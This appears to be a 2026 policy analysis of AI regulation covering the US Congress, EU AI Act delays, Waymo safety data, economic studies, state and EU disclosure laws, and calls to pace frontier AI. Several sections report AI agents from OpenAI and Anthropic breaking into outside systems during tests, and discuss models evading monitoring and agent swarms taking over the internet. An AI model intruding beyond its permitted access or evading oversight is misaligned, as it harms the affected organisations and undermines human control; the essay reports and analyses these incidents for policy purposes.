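With those numbers, Democrats need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans. So they can probably pass an AI law, but probably not over a veto from Trump.

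In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Shakeel Hashim (2026) expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing, official approval for the most powerful models and narrower pre-emption. He thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and the companies no longer want to anger Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the president's veto as a chance for light regulation that addresses the main concerns and spares innovation.

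Hashim's forecast deserves some caution because it depends on Trump changing his mind, and he dismissed a slowdown in September. But the companies' position has changed whatever Trump does. In 2025 they could hope for a federal law that removed state rules and put little in their place. A federal law written in 2027 might require developers to get permission before releasing a model. None of the state rules the companies were trying to escape required that, so some companies may come to prefer state regulation.

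### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union had already passed its law and had to decide whether to enforce it on time. The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that employers use to sort job applications, banks use to judge borrowers and police use to assess evidence. It also includes AI that serves as a safety component in products like medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

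Those duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products, delays of 16 and 12 months. The timetable for the separate rules on general-purpose models, which cover the frontier companies, did not change.

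Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case for delaying part of the EU's AI Act. His 2024 report on competitiveness warned that Europe was falling far behind the United States in technology. A year later he called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and asked the EU to pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had already asked for a two-year pause.

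They also had a practical complaint that was hard to answer. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards showing companies how to prove they had complied. It makes no sense to punish a firm for failing to meet unfinished standards, whatever one thinks of the law. But this justifies a delay only until the standards are ready, whereas the competitiveness argument could justify one indefinitely.

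The Commission expected its whole package of digital reforms, including the AI delay, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is small compared with the EU's economy, which produces about €18 trillion a year. If the high-risk rules do hold Europe back, they must do so by discouraging companies from building products, which is much harder to measure. The delay also means that people turned down for jobs by faulty software wait longer for protection, and that companies that prepared early have wasted money.

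Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School, whose work Abiri draws on, doubts that regulation explains much of Europe's gap with America. She attributes it more to Europe's shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Draghi's report cites several of the same causes. If the EU excused a start-up that cannot raise €100 million from keeping records, the start-up would still lack the capital to become a frontier developer.

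### What Waymo's record shows about delay

Driverless taxis offer some of the best evidence that slowing AI down can hurt people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

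Suppose those human drivers would have had three injury crashes per million miles, or 810 over the whole distance. Waymo would have had about 146, so it would have prevented about 660. A rule that kept the cars off the road until this year would have caused those crashes just as surely as a software fault, but no official would have had to explain them.

The estimate comes from Waymo and covers mostly city streets. It also provides little evidence about deaths, because at the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three in 270 million miles. Even so, Waymo's comparison would have to be badly wrong for an 82 percent advantage to disappear.

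Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating in cities, where its cars give more than half a million rides a week. By November 30 it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

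California's response did very little to slow innovation. The state stopped the activity that had gone wrong and left the rest alone. It could do this because it permits driverless cars in stages and requires companies to report what happens. Much of the data Waymo uses to compare itself with human drivers also comes from federal crash-reporting rules, so the best statistic supporters of fast deployment have depends partly on regulation.

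Granting permission in stages also lets regulators remove a company that should not be on the road. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had withheld footage of the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

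Arizona chose lighter regulation of self-driving cars. Waymo opened its first fully driverless service to the public there in 2020, which supports the innovation argument. But in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in the same state while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Nobody could have known then which company was typical. The harm of delaying Waymo is obvious now because it has driven 270 million miles, but a new product has no such record.

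The lesson is also hard to apply to frontier models. Insurers and police have counted human drivers' crashes for a century, but nobody has a similar baseline for a general-purpose model that both writes code and gives medical advice. A car that drives badly endangers the people around it, and its owner can park it, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

### What economists have measured

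In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen tested whether regulation reduces innovation in France, where a firm faces many extra labour rules once it has 50 employees. If the rules discourage innovation, a firm with 48 employees should hesitate to develop a product that would make it grow.

In the French data, the share of firms with patents drops sharply just below the threshold. When demand rises for their products, firms just below the threshold also respond with less new invention than smaller or larger firms do. Aghion and colleagues fitted a model of the economy to these results and estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation in France by 5 to 6 percent. Most of the loss was in minor improvements rather than breakthroughs.

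That is a real loss, though far too small to destroy an industry. The effect also comes from labour law, so its size does not carry over to AI, but the mechanism might. The FRONTIER Act would also impose heavier duties on larger developers, and a developer just below a threshold could decide to stay there. But the companies at the frontier are already many times over any likely threshold and cannot shrink to avoid it.

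The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have had a much bigger effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new ones fell by half. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the value users get from apps will fall by about a third in the long run.

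The first two figures are counts, and the third depends on a model. Many of the apps that left had few users, so their exit did little harm. The large loss comes from the apps that nobody launched. Developers cannot tell beforehand which app will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future hits. The law reached almost every app in the store at once, which left no good control group. The calculation also leaves out the value of privacy. Still, only a very large error would make the effect trivial.

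The GDPR also gives some support to the complaint about small firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers of web technology on more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the big ones, such as Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose 17 percent. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

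Researchers have less evidence on AI rules themselves, since few have been in force for long. Italy became an accidental test case when its privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians produced about half as much as expected in the first two working days, then recovered. Data on searches and traffic for tools that evade censorship showed that many people had found a way around the block. An outright ban is a poor guide to the burden of an audit, but the case does suggest that cutting people off from a tool they use reduces their output right away, and that people can get around a national rule on software.

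These studies show that a broad law with fixed costs for everyone can do real damage, though they don't measure the harms that such a law prevents. That is a good argument against modeling AI laws on the GDPR, but a much weaker one against rules that cover only five or six very rich companies.

### Is the trade-off false?

Abiri thinks that defenders of deregulation have invented a conflict between safety and success. He calls the belief that a country must give up oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first improves security more than hasty deployment damages it. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", because each country's rush leaves every country more vulnerable.

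His claim about the United States' lead is fairly well supported. The lead does amount to months, though his evidence is a shrinking percentage gap on benchmarks, and the country has kept renewing its advantage since. His evidence on whether oversight slows developers needs more scrutiny.

Much of it concerns Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which the financial regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision. Those firms raised 15 percent more money and, by another account, were authorised 40 percent faster than usual. But a sandbox helps firms through rules that would otherwise slow them down, so its success shows that a helpful regulator is better than an unhelpful one, but not whether either is better for innovation than no regulator.

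Other figures have similar problems. IBM reported that data standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but IBM sells governance software and adopted the standards voluntarily. In a survey that Abiri presents as early data on AI regulation, 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey asked about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also says that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but a review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, concludes more modestly that they have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The second finding suggests that firms invent more of what a rule rewards, so a rule that rewarded secure or controllable AI might lead them to develop more of it.

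The US Food and Drug Administration is a better example. Its median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months recently, after Congress let it charge companies fees and hire reviewers. Patients had been waiting nearly an extra year and a half, largely because the agency lacked staff. Supporters of the innovation argument can cite the earlier delays, while supporters of regulation can reply that funding the regulator shortened them.

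China's example complicates both sides' arguments. The country has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, although Sacks has said that it would obviously not restrain its own companies. Abiri reports that the requirement delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot by about six months. The delay shows, as he argues, that China is not a regulatory "wild west", but it is also about as long as the American lead in AI. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks.

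Abiri concedes that bad rules exist. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. His conclusion that "how we regulate matters far more than whether we regulate" fits this evidence better than his claim that the trade-off is largely illusory. Most of his opponents also want some rules. The Action Plan itself recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks.

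### What voters say they want

Both sides claim public support. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, interprets the November results as a vote for AI guardrails. Polls show large majorities for regulation, but the answers depend on the options pollsters offer.

| Poll of American adults | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | Are you more worried that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
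| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, go fast 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should companies develop superhuman AI? | Not until proven safe, or never 64%, as fast as possible 5% |

Gallup's question is the fairest test of the innovation argument because it mentions a tradeoff. The tradeoff is vague, though, and the question also includes data security, which hardly anyone opposes. People would probably answer differently if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, chose its own question. Pew also asked AI experts, and 56 percent of them shared the public's worry that the government would not go far enough, so the public's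 view does not come simply from unfamiliarity with the technology.

People can tell a pollster they want rules without voting on the issue. Hashim, who welcomes the results, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The clearest sign of what people will act on is the more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centers that voters passed in November.

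## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

While Congress argued over pre-emption, California, New York and the European Union adopted binding rules for frontier developers. These rules mostly require disclosure. Companies must report serious incidents and explain how they handle severe risks, but they still largely decide when a model is ready for release.

### What companies must publish and report

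California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. "Large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, have heavier duties.

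A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. All covered developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

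Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The term covers only actual catastrophes, stolen model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke this. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal injured nobody, so California would probably not have required OpenAI to report either unless it involved deception of that kind.

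New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it now defines large developers using a revenue test. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so the law could become stricter without another vote.

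The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for small or scientific projects. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also test and secure it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

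Because the Act is vague on details, independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

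| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same group | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Public documents | Framework, report on each new model | Framework, report on each new model | Training-data summary, some safety summaries |
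| For the regulator only | Incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Incidents, some company filings | Incidents, full framework and model reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Protection for staff | Employees who handle safety risks | None in this law | Workers who report breaches of the Act |
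| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. An earlier version of New York's law had fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to a copy of a law firm's article on Mondaq, but the final negotiations cut them by 90%.

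### Staff who report dangers

Regulators depend partly on employees to tell them what companies leave out of their filings. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update on what they have done in response.

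SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who noticed that nobody was monitoring a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 would have protected the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring if they worked on safety and the danger was serious enough. The law doesn't mention journalists, so it would not have expressly protected them for talking to the New York Times.

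The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision and no outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The lack of a whistleblower provision matters less than it seems, because New York's general labor law still protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

The EU protects a wider group of whistleblowers, including contractors and former staff, and the AI Office runs its own reporting tool. But the protection is for people who report breaches of the law, so an employee who reports a risky test inside a laboratory may not be protected if the AI Act does not apply to the test.

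### What stays secret

California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state's public-records law does not apply to incident reports or to summaries of internal risk. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

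This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend, with summaries for the public and details for officials. But the company makes the first decision about what to hide, and it could call an embarrassing test result a trade secret. The attorney general could later check the full text, but would first need a reason to be suspicious.

EU law gives the regulator more information than the California and New York laws do, but gives the public less. European officials can demand documents and access to a model, and must protect the confidential information they receive. A regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026 sets out how they do this and how they appoint independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the regulation.

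Confidentiality can leave the public unsure whether a company has filed a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, said that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the filing. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. A public register listing only the date and type of each report would settle such disagreements without revealing anything useful to a rival.

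### Models used only inside a company

Of the three laws, SB 53 requires the most disclosure about developers' internal use of their models, though still not much. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of this use, including the risk that a model might evade oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. It must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. If a company used a model only internally for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, SB 53 would not require a public report on the model during that time.

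The revenue test also exempts laboratories that have raised billions of dollars but sell nothing. Such a laboratory does not have to publish a framework or send these summaries, however capable its internal model is.

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether a model is on the market. The Act's preamble excludes a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a model that writes training code for a company's next product is essential to that product.

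### The dispute over Europe's research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems during tests, so the Commission's authority over those incidents is in doubt.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models on the market, but OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

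An unnamed European Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police testing, but that the EU's AI Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Dunya News reports in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle.

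The Commission has a better argument in the Hugging Face case than its laboratory comparison. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade group for small technology firms, has pointed out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore had continuing duties for that model, whatever the status of the other. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

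If every model in an incident were unreleased, the Commission would have to argue that an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in "testing". The exemption does not cover tests in "real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and an escape is not deliberate. The wording therefore favours the companies, although the exemption's purpose favours the Commission, since legislators had little reason to burden research that affects nobody outside. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the duty through the code or official guidance, but the Act's text excludes testing, so only legislators could extend the duty to cover it.

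### Results so far

Companies have published the frameworks that the laws require. Anthropic released one for California in December 2025, and OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in 2026. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the most specific public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because the law requires companies to follow the rules they write, they are safer if they write them vaguely.

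California keeps companies' incident reports confidential, and its first yearly summary is not due until 2027, so nobody outside the state government can tell how many incidents companies have reported. New York's requirements have not yet taken effect.

In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the term "serious incident" rather narrowly, though the law does not clearly define how serious an incident has to be.

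The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

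Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily handed over documents on the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests concern the Hugging Face case and three outside organisations whose systems an Anthropic model had entered. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and its planned formal investigations could slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In that case, the Commission would not need to win the argument about incident reports, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption.

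The Commission has not fined any developer under these rules. The AI Office has few people for the work. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions, which suits a small regulator but may let a company delay any formal finding.

### Why disclosure rules won more support

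SB 53 passed its final vote in the California Senate by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and New York's amendment passed that state's Senate by 58 to 1 (AI Law Wiki). Legislators in both states had already passed stricter bills, so these margins do not show that they preferred disclosure to stricter rules. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governors and some of the companies objected to these bills.

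Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The company already published most of what the law requires, so its costs would hardly rise, while less open rivals would have to disclose more. The endorsement was self-interested, but making rivals disclose more is also a good argument for the law. A company that voluntarily publishes a bad test result may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a shared requirement removes that disadvantage.

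In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to reduce duplication by treating companies that had signed the EU code as complying with California's rules. Having to report under two or three systems is a reasonable complaint, but it is a small burden compared with delaying a model. Newsom could also present the law as good for business. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) promises both innovation and public safety.

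The rules do not bind every competitor equally. DeepSeek's V3 would have needed about 30 times as much training computation to reach California's threshold. Large Chinese developers can reach it, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from one with no American business. Not all American companies supported the rules. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors, chose as its first target Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly.

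### Paperwork, leaks and dangerous releases

Disclosure laws have changed more than critics who call them paperwork recognize. In 2025 Google and xAI published model cards weeks late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1. A large developer that publishes late or not at all for a new frontier model now risks a fine in California. The state also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a leaked email that contradicts a developer's report could become evidence in court.

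The criticism is fairer when applied to standards. Companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them as long as they publish their reasons. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause in February 2026. A framework may also contain a clause like OpenAI's, which allows weaker safeguards if a rival is careless. A law that makes OpenAI follow its framework also gives that clause legal standing, and OpenAI could use rivals' mandatory reports as evidence for invoking it.

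Deadlines also don't help with incidents that a company fails to notice. OpenAI had identified the Medicare intrusion by August 12. If the intrusion had counted under the state laws and both had been in force, the company would have had to report it by August 15 in New York and August 27 in California, but no deadline would have made OpenAI notice it sooner. The EU's scientific advisers told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

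All three laws let companies keep technical details from the public, and the warning that mandatory disclosure will help rivals and attackers applies mainly to those details. Judging by Ding's model, reporting confidentially to regulators should reduce the extra racing that a public warning can cause. Confidential reporting moves the risk to the regulators, because an office that holds full reports from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies. California's office is a less attractive target because it receives summaries, but summaries also make it harder for officials to spot a mistake.

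Critics of the American laws are right that disclosure alone cannot stop a dangerous release. A developer could publish a report admitting a serious risk and release the model the same day, provided its own framework allowed it. The report might help victims sue later or persuade customers to stay away. EU law goes further. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and it lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can use that power only once the model is on the market, and by then people may have downloaded the weights.

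## The September 2026 call to slow down and the White House accord

California, New York and the European Union let AI companies decide how fast they improve their models. In the summer of 2026, people inside those companies began asking for a way to slow down. By mid-September the heads of four companies had endorsed the idea, but the agreement they reached with President Trump two weeks later did not include it.

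### The employees' statement and the resignations

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

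The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, and did not ask their own employers to slow down now. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs this kind of assurance. The signatures provided some of that assurance, though chief scientists don't usually make the final decision on release dates.

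Other employees gave up on changing their companies from within. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

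In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave too. The case against leaving is that a company that loses its most worried employees will probably be worse at noticing when a test goes unmonitored. But two OpenAI employees did notice before the summer's incidents, and their executives continued the tests. Coxon may have had more influence by leaving, although the Hugging Face break-in had already made the public more receptive.

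### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on September 12 for the whole industry to slow down. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him the same day. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) took this as a sign that the idea was gaining support.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it "recursive self-improvement" when an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic had not reached that point, but its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

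His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Good evidence supports his account of the misbehavior, but the timetable is his guess, and he offers no calculation for it.

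Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers proposed a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology with bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong. He believes that one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time well. Each generation of models is more dangerous as well as more informative, and at some point the danger will outweigh what researchers can learn from a stronger model. This limits the argument a skeptic could draw from Amodei's reasoning, that companies should keep going because the models of 2028 will be even more informative than today's.

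By "pacing", Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training would continue. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
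2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that the other two are requests to everyone else. The commitment also does not require Anthropic to slow down, because a company could admit evaluators, answer all their questions and still train its next model as fast as before.

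Admitting evaluators first still makes sense. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two selfish firms can sustain a slowdown only if each quickly finds out when the other cheats. Evaluators inside every company could help firms find out sooner. But they can check a promise to slow down only after someone has made one.

### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation, with five principles. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. California's SB 53 already requires companies to do some of what the first principle calls for. The last two principles would restrict how fast a company could develop AI even if it had disclosed everything, which no American law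 does now.

Some arithmetic shows why a limit might aim at *full* self-improvement. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of research work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that work *k* times as fast. People do the rest at their usual speed. Research as a whole then goes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

times as fast as before. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. If AI did 26 percent of the work 100 times as fast as people, research would speed up by only about a third. At 90 percent it would go nine times as fast, and at 100 percent, 100 times as fast. The last few tasks that people keep matter enormously, because everything else has to wait for them.

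A rule that reserved a tenth of the work for people would therefore cap the speed-up at tenfold, however fast the AI became. But if people came to do their share by just clicking "approve", the company could exceed the cap while technically following the rule. Anthropic's 26 percent is also a weak basis for a legal limit, since it relies on ratings by the company's own models and counts work that Claude led rather than work it did alone. Legislators could instead limit the computing power a company uses for automated research, which an inspector could measure more easily.

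Amodei opposes broad pre-emption. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. But he criticizes Amodei for asserting, without argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on this belief. If competent, moderately cautious companies cannot make very powerful AI safe, then Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race to show others how to run it responsibly.

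### What the companies signed

Trump had dismissed a slowdown the day after Amodei's first essay. On September 29 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, signed the same day, that replaces the older term in government use.)

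The text fills about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The people running the controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways |
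| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
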